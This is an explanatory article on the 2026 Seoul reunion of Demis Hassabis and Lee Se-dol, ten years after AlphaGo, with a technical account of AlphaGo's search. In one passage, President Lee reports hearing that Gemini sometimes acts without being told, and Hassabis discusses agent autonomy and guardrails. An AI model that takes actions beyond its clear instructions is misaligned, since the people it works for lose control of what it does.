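# The 2026 reunion of Demis Hassabis and Lee Se-dol in Seoul, ten years after AlphaGo

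## What was the 2016 match, and who are Hassabis and Lee?

On 29 April 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the artificial intelligence (AI) company Google DeepMind, met the retired South Korean Go champion Lee Se-dol at a Google event in Seoul. Ten years earlier in Seoul, the company's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee by four games to one at Go, a board game that many researchers had expected to remain too hard for computers for another decade. At the reunion Hassabis predicted a golden age of science. Lee wanted AI as a partner and warned that people could lose the initiative in their own thinking.

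### The game of Go

Go, which Koreans call baduk, began in ancient China. Two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns placing a stone on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds an opposing group removes it from the board. Whoever controls more territory at the end wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White gets points in compensation (7.5 in the 2016 match). A player who sees no way to win can resign, and strong players usually do so long before the points are counted.

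Professionals hold ranks from 1 dan up to 9 dan. When players of unequal strength want a close game, the weaker one places handicap stones on the board before play starts, and the number needed roughly measures the gap between them. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs had beaten 9-dan professionals only with a head start of four or five stones, about what a strong amateur would need.

Computers were so bad at Go partly because the game has so many possible positions. The board has 361 points, and each can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. Roughly one in a hundred of those is legal, leaving about 10^170, a number that Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking them all is hopeless, since a machine that had checked a billion billion positions every second since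 the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36.

Size doesn't fully explain why Go was hard for computers, because chess is also far too big to search exhaustively, and IBM's Deep Blue still beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue searched many moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with rules that its programmers had refined by hand. Go offers several times as many moves per turn, and nobody had written good rules for scoring a Go position. The mathematician I. J. Good anticipated the scoring problem in 1965, when he wrote that Go depends more on judgement than chess does. Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reports that Google's executives made the same contrast with Deep Blue during the match, saying that AlphaGo tried to approximate human intuition instead.

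### Hassabis, DeepMind and AlphaGo

Hassabis, a Londoner, was a chess prodigy who reached master standard at 13. He helped design the video game Theme Park as a teenager, later ran his own game studio, then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in 2014.

DeepMind used games as a testing ground. In a post on Google's Korean blog just after the match, Hassabis wrote that the company aimed to build multi-purpose AI that learns for itself, then use it on problems such as climate change and the diagnosis of disease. The end point of that work is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Definitions and predicted dates vary. Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role*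 (2026) defines AGI only as intelligence comparable to a human's across a broad range of tasks. Hassabis set a much harder test in his March 2026 essay, writing that a system with true creativity would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo had only found new ways to play it.

AlphaGo relied on neural networks, which are large webs of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strength of the links between these units until the outputs are good enough. AlphaGo's networks first learned to imitate the moves of strong human players. They then trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for the results of its actions instead of showing it correct answers. The rewards came from self-play, in which AlphaGo played against copies of itself.

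In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a private match at DeepMind's London office. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without handicap stones. DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, when it published the method in *Nature*. Fan was a 2-dan professional ranked 633rd in the world, and the company wanted a much stronger opponent.

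### Lee Se-dol

Lee grew up on Bigeumdo, an island off the south-western coast of Korea. He turned professional in 1995, at 12, and reached 9 dan in 2003. He was known for moves that other professionals would not risk. His game from April 2003 is still famous for its "broken ladder". A ladder is a zigzag chase across the board, and it fails if the fleeing stones can connect to a friendly stone in their path. Beginners learn never to start a ladder that will fail, because the chaser is left with weak stones everywhere. Lee started one on purpose, used it to capture a different group, and won.

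Fortune credited Lee with 18 international titles, and CNN (2019), citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, gave the same 18 plus 32 domestic ones. Courthouse News, carrying a report by the agency AFP, called him an "18-time world Go champion". That slightly overstates his record, because four of the 18 are wins in the Asian TV Cup, a small fast-play event for players from Korea, China and Japan. Without them, Lee has 14 major world titles. With all 18 counted, he ranked second in the game's history for international titles when he played AlphaGo, behind his compatriot Lee Chang-ho, who had 21.

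Lee was not the top-ranked player in March 2016. Ke Jie of China had held first place in one widely used world ranking since late 2014. (A later version of AlphaGo beat Ke 3–0 in May 2017.) Hassabis carefully described Lee at the time as the player whom people had regarded as the world's best over the previous ten years.

### What people expected

Lee expected to win easily. He accepted the challenge within five minutes and told reporters he would win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. In a television interview that February, he said that if he won 4–1, DeepMind might be able to claim the real success. Lee (2024) recalled in *8 years later* that he had taken the invitation for a casual experiment and underestimated how powerful AI could be.

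His confidence was reasonable given what he knew. AlphaGo's games against Fan were the only public record of its strength, and Go experts had found mistakes in them, particularly in how the program handled the board as a whole. Nobody outside DeepMind knew how much it had improved in the five months since. Canadian computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer expected Lee to win, comparing AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, put the chances at fifty-fifty.

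These forecasts complicate the common claim, which Hassabis repeated in 2026, that AlphaGo won "a decade before" experts thought possible. Fortune was more exact at the time, reporting that until AlphaGo beat Fan, experts had expected a computer victory over a human professional to take at least another decade. So forecasters were most surprised in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that result. By March some well-informed people already gave the program an even chance, but the match would still shock Lee and the wider public.

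### The match

The match ran from 9 to 15 March 2016 at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul. Each side had two hours per game, followed by three overtime periods of one minute each. AlphaGo ran on Google's servers in the United States, and Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, sat opposite Lee and placed the program's stones. The two sides had agreed to play all five games whatever the score, and every game ended in a resignation.

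| Game | Date | Black | White | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | Lee | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 280 |

Lee appeared to be in control of the first game until near the end, but lost. In the second, commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, and Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead. His third loss settled the match. In the fourth game Lee's move 78 turned a difficult position around, and he told reporters he would not trade the win for anything in the world. He then asked to play black in the last game, because he had won with white and thought a win with black would be worth more. Hassabis agreed. Lee lost that game, the longest of the five at 280 moves,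 and said he had failed and never wanted to play this kind of match again.

The winner's prize was $1 million. DeepMind said it would give the money to UNICEF, groups that support science and mathematics education, and Go organisations. Lee received $150,000 for playing and another $20,000 for his win.

It is uncertain how many people watched the match. Hassabis wrote in 2026 that over 200 million people did, but he gave no source for the number. In his March 2016 post on the Korean blog, he reported tens of millions of viewers for the live broadcasts in China and 200 million page views for a hashtag about the match on the Chinese social network Weibo. One person can account for dozens of page views. The audience was certainly enormous for a board game, but the figure of 200 million people is best read as Google's own estimate.

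### The reaction in South Korea

People in Seoul stopped in the street to watch the games on screens. Hassabis reported that sales of Go boards jumped, and Lee later wrote that the game became even more popular in Korea after the match. Both accounts appeared on Google's own blogs, and Google had an interest in presenting the match favorably. The Korea Baduk Association, which governs the professional game, gave AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan rank.

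Courthouse News wrote in its report on Lee's retirement that the match had raised both the game's profile and fears about how far machine learning could go. Koreans had watched live as a national hero lost to a foreign company's software, days after he had predicted a comfortable win. The Korean press coined the name "AlphaGo shock" for the experience. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026), an article in the daily Segye Ilbo, still used the phrase in July 2026 without explaining it.

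### The two men since

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined Google DeepMind, the post he held when he met Lee again. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

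Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, a little over three months after the reunion. That day Google published staff messages from him and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and Alphabet, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. According to these messages, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continues to lead Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily running as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Hassabis told staff he wanted time for the big picture because AGI now felt "close at hand", whereas in his March 2016 post he had written that there was still a long way to go.

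The press saw reasons for the move beyond Hassabis wanting to free up his time. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, pointed out that Google's next flagship model was running months late and that the company had lost several senior researchers, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and had left for the rival laboratory Anthropic. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role, but the delays may still have affected the timing.

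Lee retired in November 2019, three and a half years after the match, giving the strength of AI as a reason. Since February 2025 he has been a collaborating professor at UNIST, a science and technology university in the city of Ulsan, and his appointment runs to February 2028. According to UNIST (2025), he belongs to the mechanical engineering department and the graduate school of AI, and helps teach a year-long course in which students design board games.

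He has also spoken publicly about AI's effect on workers, with some humour about his own case. *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* (연, 2026) reported that in August 2026 he described himself as someone who had lost his job to AI and said there was no need to panic. Two months later he was promoting a programme on the Korean broadcaster KBS in which he looks for a second career. *바둑알 대신 벽돌 든 '백수' 이세돌…"제2의 직업 찾기"* (이데일리, 2026) describes him holding bricks instead of Go stones. He said there that he had always thought AI would spread from Go to the rest of society, but had not expected it to happen so soon.

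## What happened and what was said in Seoul in April 2026?

Hassabis spent three full days in Seoul, and his reunion with Lee took up only part of the last day. It was his first trip to Korea in ten years. In 2016 he came for the match and had no other public engagements, according to Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub for Manufacturing* (2026). This time he met the president, the science minister and the heads of the country's four biggest conglomerates before the anniversary event.

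| Day | Time | Event | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 27 April | 3 p.m. | Meeting with President Lee | Blue House |
| Monday 27 April | Later that day | Signing with Bae Kyung-hoon, science minister | Four Seasons Hotel |
| Tuesday 28 April | Morning | Chung Eui-sun, chairman of Hyundai Motor Group | Somewhere in Seoul |
| Tuesday 28 April | 11:50 a.m. | Lunch with Koo Kwang-mo, chairman of LG Group | LG Twin Towers |
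| Tuesday 28 April | About 3 p.m. | Lee Jae-yong, chairman of Samsung Electronics | Samsung's Seocho offices |
| Tuesday 28 April | Evening | Dinner with Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group | Not reported |
| Wednesday 29 April | Breakfast | Google DeepMind's closed roundtable with 17 companies | Not reported |
| Wednesday 29 April | Morning | Google for Korea, with the plaque for Lee and a game against Shin Jin-seo | Westin Josun Hotel |

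### The meeting with President Lee

President Lee wants South Korea to rank among the world's top three AI powers, and The Asia Business Daily's *'AlphaGo Father' CEO Hassabis Visits Korea* presents the meeting as part of that effort. The previous autumn, the president had met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and Masayoshi Son of the investment group SoftBank.

The conversation at the Blue House, the presidential office, started with Go. President Lee told Hassabis that the defeat of a famous Korean professional had shocked the entire nation, and Hassabis answered that it had been an important match to win. According to the Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*, which quotes much of the exchange, the president then asked whether anyone could still surpass AlphaGo. Hassabis said that would be extremely difficult now, but that a human and an AI playing together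 might have a chance against another AI. He gave the president a Go board that he and Lee Se-dol had signed.

President Lee wondered whether AI would serve human welfare or could turn into an attack on people and a threat to world peace, and said it seemed impossible to know. Hassabis replied that he had spent a 30-year career on AI because of what it could do for science and medicine, but agreed that it also carried numerous risks.

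The president then brought up Gemini, Google's AI model. He said he used it often but had heard that it sometimes did things nobody had told it to do, and he asked whether this was a bug. Hassabis answered that when people give such a model imprecise guidance, its results can go in slightly different directions. He added that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, would get more autonomy as they grew more powerful, and that safety mechanisms under human control, which he called guardrails, would then be essential.

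His first answer covers only part of the question. Vague instructions explain why a model might do something slightly different from what its user had in mind, but not why it would go beyond clear instructions, which is more worrying and a natural reading of what the president asked. *President Lee meets with CEO Hassabis of Google Deep Mind in Seoul*, Lee Sung Jun's article in the Diplomacy Journal, makes the exchange sound lighter. In it, the president jokingly complains about unexpected answers, which are a much smaller problem than uninstructed actions. The Asia Business Daily's version is probably closer to the conversation, because it quotes both men at length while the Diplomacy Journal summarises in rough English.

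The Diplomacy Journal reports that Hassabis named two dangers, malicious use and AI that makes decisions independently. He called for minimum guardrails, shared by all countries, that cover AI systems from design to security. President Lee said that international standards for safe AI were badly lacking. Hassabis agreed, and said they would be hard to get while companies were competing so intensely and the United States and China were technological rivals. He suggested that a few countries start building a framework together. Lee Sung Jun lists these as Korea, the United States and Singapore, but The Next Web's *Google DeepMind to open its first AI campus in the world* (2026) names the United Kingdom instead of the United States, which fits better with Hassabis's remark about superpower rivalry.

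They also discussed jobs. Hassabis told the president that AGI could arrive by about 2030 and said its effect on employment was difficult to predict, but that the world needed to consider new economic models that redistribute wealth. President Lee has argued for over 20 years for a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone whether or not they work. He asked whether the time for it had now come. (MLex's *South Korean president urges global AI norms, deepens ties with DeepMind* (2026), summarising the official statement, words the question as whether the AI era makes basic income more necessary.)

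Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, told reporters afterwards that Hassabis had agreed about the need for a basic income. According to Kim, Hassabis suggested that the state could provide housing, education, transport and health care while keeping some market principles, and that workers should get support as robots become more productive. These ideas are rather different from a basic income. Public services can accompany one, but many people propose them as a replacement. So Hassabis may have agreed with the president's aim more than with his policy. The report that he agreed also comes from the president's office, and the president has promoted a basic income for two decades.

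### The agreement with the science ministry

Later on Monday, Hassabis and Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, signed a memorandum of understanding at the Four Seasons, the hotel where Lee had played AlphaGo. Such a memorandum is a statement of intent and usually isn't binding. According to Financial News' *Hassabis* (2026), Hassabis described three areas of work: advancing science by sharing models, training the next generation of AI researchers, and AI safety.

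The science part is the most detailed. It supports K-Moonshot, a programme the ministry had recently launched to make Korean research more productive and tackle large national problems. An unsigned web article, *South Korea and Google DeepMind Establish Strategic Partnership for AI Research*, says the programme covers eight strategic sectors up to 2035, including quantum technology, space and advanced biotechnology. Google DeepMind's role is narrower and centres on the life sciences, energy, weather and climate.

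Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) names five systems that Korean scientists might use:

- AlphaFold, which more than 85,000 researchers in Korea already use.
- AlphaGenome, which helps scientists understand how mutations in human DNA affect what genes do.
- AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that designs and improves algorithms.
- AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that helps researchers come up with hypotheses and check them.
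- WeatherNext, which could help predict the effects of extreme weather and manage renewable power on the electricity grid.

Google DeepMind's wording is cautious. The company said it would "begin by exploring collaborations" with Seoul National University, the science and technology university KAIST and three of the ministry's centres for AI in biology. It was also "exploring" internships for Korean students. The fairly short announcement uses forms of the word "explore" five times and gives no budget, number of staff or deadline. The company also undertook to work with the Korean AI Safety Institute on research and best practices, but didn't specify which research. This is normal for a document signed on the first day of a visit, but it means the agreement mostly opened discussions.

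The firmest promise was a Google AI Campus in Seoul, which Google DeepMind's announcement describes as "an AI-focused facility within its Seoul offices". Kim told reporters that leading Korean scientists would use Google's latest models there and do research with the company's staff, and that the campus would take on interns. The Korean side expected startups to use it too.

The Next Web calls this campus the company's first AI campus in the world, and the Diplomacy Journal also describes it as the first of its kind anywhere. But Kim said it would be the first outside the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and DigitalToday (2026), a Korean technology news site, says the same. Kim's version is more credible because he took part in the talks, and headline writers could easily have dropped "outside Britain." His statement can't mean that Google DeepMind had never worked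 outside Britain, because the company already had research teams in several other countries. Google DeepMind's own announcement doesn't describe the campus as a first of any kind.

The promise of staff has a similar problem. Korean officials asked Google to send at least ten researchers, and The Next Web quotes Kim as saying that Hassabis "instantly accepted". But in the same article, Hassabis confirms only that he would actively consider sending people. He was vaguer at the signing, where he said he hoped for active exchanges of people and that the two sides had discussed how to set up a working-level team. The promise of ten researchers was oral, and only the Korean side has described it in public.

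Officials and Google said in April that the campus would open before the end of 2026. By early December, neither appears to have announced an opening. Hassabis stepped down in August, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since been largely responsible for keeping the promises Hassabis made in Seoul.

Google had been trying for years to get the Korean government's permission to take detailed map data out of the country for Google Maps. Reporters evidently wondered whether the presidential meeting was connected to this, since Kim said the two matters were "completely unrelated".

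### The four conglomerates

Hassabis spent Tuesday with companies that Google buys from, sells to or builds things with. Financial News' *Hassabis Meets Heads of Korea's Top Four Conglomerates to Discuss Expanding Cooperation* (2026) gives the order of the meetings. All four meetings were private, so its account of what was discussed is mostly informed guesswork from people in the industry.

Each side's interests were fairly clear. SK hynix, part of SK Group, makes high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory chip that sits close to an AI processor and feeds it data. Google needs this memory for the Tensor Processing Unit, the AI chip it designs for itself. Samsung makes the same kind of memory and puts Gemini on its Galaxy phones, so it is both a supplier and a customer. Hyundai owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, which had agreed in January to develop the "brain" of its humanoid robot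 Atlas with Google DeepMind. The partners hope to have Atlas working in Hyundai's American factories in 2028. LG wants AI for its home appliances and robots.

The next day Hassabis praised Korea as "amazing at manufacturing from chips to robotics" and said it had everything it needed to become a world leader in AI. He may well be right, though he had spent the previous day with the heads of Korean manufacturers, some of which Google depends on.

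### Google for Korea

Google for Korea is an annual event where Google's Korean subsidiary presents its products and partners. The theme of the sixth edition, in 2026, was the past ten years of AI and the direction of the next ten. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026) and DigitalToday both describe it largely as a business event, with the AlphaGo anniversary as its centrepiece.

The day began with a closed breakfast for 17 companies, including Hyundai, the internet company Kakao and the entertainment company CJ ENM. Karim Ayoub, a vice president of Google DeepMind, gave the opening remarks. Seulgi Son (2026), a reporter for DigitalToday, spoke to guests including Kim Jong-yoon, chief executive of the Korean AI company ScatterLab. Kim had asked about "jagged intelligence", the tendency of AI models to handle very hard problems well but get simple ones wrong. By Kim's account, the answer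 was that even the leading laboratories didn't know exactly why it happens, and that fixing it would take three or four fundamental innovations. This was much more doubtful than anything said on the main stage later that morning.

Yoon Koo, the head of Google Korea, opened the public event by calling the AlphaGo match a historic milestone that brought AI's potential together with human creativity. He said Gemini use was growing faster in Korea than anywhere else in the Asia-Pacific region, and that 82 per cent of users there defined AI as a partner that helps them grow. Neither DigitalToday nor The Asia Business Daily says who asked these users or how the question was worded.

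Google launched AI Ollim, a brand for its AI training courses, and added a practice test for TOEIC, a widely used English exam, to Gemini. Carolina Parada, who works on robotics at Google DeepMind, showed a video of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot using a new Gemini model for robots. The company also talked about a headset it was making with Samsung, smart glasses with Samsung and the eyewear brand Gentle Monster, and AI features for Kakao's messaging app and LG Uplus's phone service.

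One of the products relates to the worry that Lee raised. Choi Hyun-jung, an engineering director at Google DeepMind, presented LearnLM, an AI model for education that Google designed to help students find answers themselves instead of giving them the answers. Google's decision to advertise this suggests that ordinary chatbots can tempt students to skip the thinking.

Hassabis also played a short commemorative game against Shin Jin-seo, Korea's leading professional. The organisers had billed it as a way to see how Go had changed since AI arrived. The Asia Business Daily calls Hassabis an expert at both chess and Go, but he is an amateur, and a brief game against one of the world's best players can't show much about that change. Financial News printed a photograph of the two at the board but gives no result. The game was ceremonial, like the plaque of appreciation that Google DeepMind gave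 Lee.

Google organised the event, invited the guests and supplied the photographs of Hassabis and Lee that The Asia Business Daily printed. Hassabis was addressing business partners and users of his company's products, and optimism about AI is good for Google's business. His predictions could still be right, and he had said much the same to the president two days earlier. But nobody on stage seems to have pressed him on them, and Son remarks that Google DeepMind offered no concrete definition of AGI or method for reaching it. Lee was there to accept an award and had good reasons to be gracious, which makes it notable that he voiced any doubts.

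### What Hassabis said

*DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Hassabis began by saying he was glad to be back in Seoul, "kind of the center of where it all started". He said the city would always have a special place in his heart and that the match had signalled the start of a decade of incredible advances. He added that the match could feel like yesterday, but also like a hundred years ago because so much had happened since.

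Calling Seoul "where it all started" is generous to his hosts. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui in London, and researchers had been making rapid progress with neural networks for several years before that. The wider public noticed when AlphaGo played in Seoul. The phrase is fair enough for Korea, since the match convinced the country at once that AI mattered.

When someone asked about the match, Hassabis chose move 37, which he called the "most incredible moment" and said showed that AI can be creative. Many people in the room probably remembered the match more fondly for move 78, which won Lee his only game. But move 37 suited Hassabis's argument that if a program can find a good move that human experts would not have considered, perhaps a similar program can find a good scientific idea that they have missed. His example was AlphaFold, which he said had solved a 50-year-old problem in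 biology and was only the beginning of what AI would bring to science and medicine.

The Korea Times reported that Hassabis said AI's creativity could bring a new "renaissance" of human flourishing in science. He thought "we could maybe even like solve all diseases" within 10 to 20 years, and he expected AI to help with the environment and new sources of energy.

The hedge "We could maybe even" soon disappeared. In Son's article, which is in translated English, Hassabis says that AI *would* conquer all diseases within 10 to 20 years, which turns something he considers possible into a forecast. The Korea Times has the words he actually spoke, so any fair test of the prediction should start from the weaker version, though even that is an extraordinary claim. He also didn't explain what solving a disease means. Understanding its cause, having a drug that works and getting that drug to every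 patient are separate steps, and the last depends on much besides science.

He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution without such hedges, saying it would be ten times as powerful and unfold ten times as fast. He said this about AGI at Monday's signing ceremony and repeated it on Wednesday. The Industrial Revolution took roughly a century to transform Britain, so ten times the speed would mean about a decade. He gave no measure of impact, and it isn't obvious what ten times the Industrial Revolution would look like in incomes, life expectancy or anything else that historians count, so the comparison is best taken to mean that the change will be very big and come very soon.

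On 29 April Hassabis used the word "renaissance", though people often sum up his message as a "golden age" of science. That phrase comes from his meeting with President Lee on Monday, where, according to the Diplomacy Journal, he said that humanity was entering a new golden age of scientific discovery. The journal paraphrases him rather than quoting him directly. The golden age is about discovery and has already begun, whereas the renaissance still lies ahead and, in Son's account, is one "in which humanity prospers". Science could speed up a great deal without making most people better off, at least for a while, so evidence of a golden age isn't necessarily evidence of a renaissance.

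Some of what he said was prepared. He told the audience that AlphaGo had proved the potential of AI and signalled that Google had the technical foundations for solving real scientific problems, and that its methods were now paving the way to AGI. Google (2026) had made the same points, in the same order and in nearly the same words, in an anniversary post on its Vietnamese blog in March. His looser remark about diseases sounds much more spontaneous.

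In a more modest comment that got less attention, Hassabis said that even the leading laboratories didn't yet fully understand the potential of AI models, according to Financial News. He meant this as encouragement for young people, who would use these tools to build new businesses and would in effect have "superpowers". It is also a good reason to be cautious about any forecast for the next 20 years, including his own.

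### What Lee said

Before the event, The Asia Business Daily announced a special talk in which Hassabis and Lee would recall the match and share stories from behind the scenes. It is unclear whether this took place as planned. The newspaper's report from the day describes a conversation between Hassabis and the writer Cho Seung-yeon and gives Lee's remarks separately, but a Google Korea photo caption says that Hassabis and Lee "held a dialogue". Son reports Lee's words together with the presentation of the plaque. The simplest explanation is that Cho interviewed Hassabis, and that Lee joined him on stage for the plaque and spoke then. None of these accounts reports either Hassabis or Lee asking the other a question.

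Hassabis and Lee may have been answering different questions, and Lee may not have had the predictions about disease and energy in mind. It would therefore be a mistake to read their remarks as a debate in which Hassabis promised a renaissance and Lee replied with a warning.

Lee's warning is also very short. Son paraphrases it in the last sentence of a long article, writing that Lee took a cautious view and said that people should use AI as a partner for collaboration and that humans could lose the initiative in their thinking. The Korea Times, The Asia Business Daily and Financial News all left it out. Son's English is a translation, probably by machine, since one Korean verb is left untranslated in the middle of a sentence. The article also gives the weekdays of both the event and the president's meeting as one day too early. Because the error is consistent, it seems to come from the translation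 and is no reason to doubt that Lee gave the warning. But the word "initiative" may be the translator's, so it is weak evidence of Lee's exact wording.

The sentence also doesn't make clear how its two halves connect. Lee might have meant that people will keep the initiative as long as they treat AI as a partner, so that the danger lies in using it badly, or that they could lose it even then, because AI is so much stronger. A careful user could follow the first reading as advice. The second is closer to what happened to professional Go players, who had no control over how strong the machines became.

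The word "partner" suited the occasion, since Yoon had just told the audience that most Korean users saw AI as one. The remark about initiative was awkward, because it is the only one in the accounts of the main event to suggest that AI might harm people who use it as intended. When Hassabis discussed risks that week, he talked about malicious use and systems acting on their own.

Lee spoke more, and warmly, about the match itself. He called it an unforgettable and precious memory that had pushed him to redefine the meaning of his life. The Asia Business Daily, which says it used AI to translate its article, reports that he called it "an incredible stroke of luck" and a turning point. His warmth is striking because he had given AI as a reason for retiring. His feelings may have changed in ten years, and the setting may also have encouraged him to stress the happier side.

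Lee said that everything had changed after AI arrived. He had always taken pride in playing creatively, he said, and facing AlphaGo made him realise how narrow his perspective on Go had been.

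## How did AlphaGo choose its moves, and what happened at moves 37 and 78?

Hassabis told his Seoul audience that move 37 showed AI can be creative. That claim depends partly on how AlphaGo worked, because copying the move from an old game would not have shown creativity. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), published in *Nature* six weeks before the match, explained DeepMind's design. Its 20 authors include Hassabis and his eventual successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu.

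A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. A program can make such a game manageable by considering fewer moves in each position, and by stopping its search well before the end of the game and estimating who is winning. AlphaGo used two neural networks to do this. Its policy network estimated how likely each legal move was to be worth considering, and its value network estimated who would win from a given position.

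### Learning which moves to consider

DeepMind first trained the policy network on 160,000 human games from KGS, an internet Go server, all between players it ranked from 6 to 9 dan. These are amateur ranks, so the network learned mostly from strong amateurs. The games supplied 29.4 million positions. For each position, the network had to predict the next move, and training adjusted its connections to give the move the human played a higher probability. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed to draw images that are also good at the arithmetic neural networks use.

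The most accurate version predicted the human move 57.0 per cent of the time in positions it had not seen, when the best result from any other group was 44.4 per cent. AlphaGo didn't use that version against Fan Hui, because it was too slow. That version averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. A smaller network took 5 milliseconds and still got 55.4 per cent right. When DeepMind tried each in the full program, the slower one won only 5 per cent of its games against the faster one.

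A network that imitates people learns the moves people play, which aren't always the moves that win. So DeepMind made a copy of the network and improved it by having it play randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Each game ended in a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and training then made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less so. The copy played 1.28 million games in a day. In his anniversary essay, Hassabis puts the number in the hundreds of thousands, which is too low. The improved network beat the imitator in more than 80 per cent of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time.

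The finished program still used the network trained to imitate human players to suggest moves, because it played better that way. Silver and colleagues suspected that people choose a varied range of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on the single best one. AlphaGo's search for move 37 therefore started from an estimate of what a strong human amateur would play.

### Learning who is winning

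DeepMind used the self-play network mainly to produce training data for the value network. It had first tried to train the value network on the human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same final result, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions from its training set and 0.37 on new ones.

DeepMind therefore had the program play about 30 million games against itself and kept only one position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234, which meant the network had learned something general about positions. Training took a week on 50 GPUs.

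Before this, programs usually judged a Go position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counting the wins. These simulated games are called playouts or rollouts. The value network was more accurate than playouts that used a fast, simple move predictor. It was nearly as accurate as playouts that used the much stronger self-play network, and it needed 15,000 times less computation.

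### Searching ahead

AlphaGo combines the two networks through Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort examining continuations of the moves that look best so far. The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo already used this method, with playouts and simpler move predictors.

On every turn AlphaGo ran a large number of simulations, each with four steps:

1. Start from the current position and follow the tree of continuations examined so far, choosing a move for each side in turn, until the path reaches the edge of the tree. The position there is called a leaf.
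2. If the search has come this way often enough (more than 40 times in the published version), add the next position to the tree and get move probabilities for it from the policy network.
3. Estimate who is winning at the leaf.
4. Pass that estimate back up the path and update the record of every move on it.

In the first step, the search always takes the move with the highest value of this expression:

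Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a))

- s is the position and a is a move available in it.
- Q(s,a) is the average result of all simulations so far that went through the move, from −1 (a certain loss for the side to move) to +1 (a certain win).
- P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search.
- N(s,a) is how many simulations have tried the move, and ΣN is the total for all moves in that position.
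- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. DeepMind used 5.

The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has so far rarely tried. Because N(s,a) is in the denominator, the bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, and eventually the move's results count for far more than its prior.

For the third step AlphaGo combined two estimates of the leaf:

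V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

Here v is the value network's estimate and z is the result, +1 or −1, of one fast playout from the leaf. The playout used a move predictor that matched human moves only 24.2 per cent of the time but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, so v and z counted equally.

AlphaGo was much stronger when it judged positions with both the value network and playouts than with either alone. It scored 2,890 on the Elo scale with both, 2,416 with only playouts, and 2,177 with only the value network. A lead of 230 points on this scale means winning about 79 per cent of games. The policy network on its own, with no search, scored 1,517.

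When its time was up, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most often during its search. Choosing the move with the highest average value would have been riskier, because a move tried only a few times can have a high average by luck.

### A worked example

Suppose AlphaGo has three candidate moves. The numbers here are invented, except for c = 5 and λ = 0.5, which come from the paper. The policy network strongly prefers A and B and gives C a prior of 1 in 10,000. An untried move starts with a Q of 0, which means an even game.

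| Simulations so far | Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A | 0.6000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0.04999 | 0.04999 |
| 10,000 | B | 0.3999 | 4,000 | 0 | 0.04998 | 0.04998 |
| 10,000 | C | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |
| 20,000 | A | 0.6000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0.0707 | 0.0707 |
| 20,000 | B | 0.3999 | 4,000 | 0 | 0.0707 | 0.0707 |
| 20,000 | C | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.0000 | 0.2000 |

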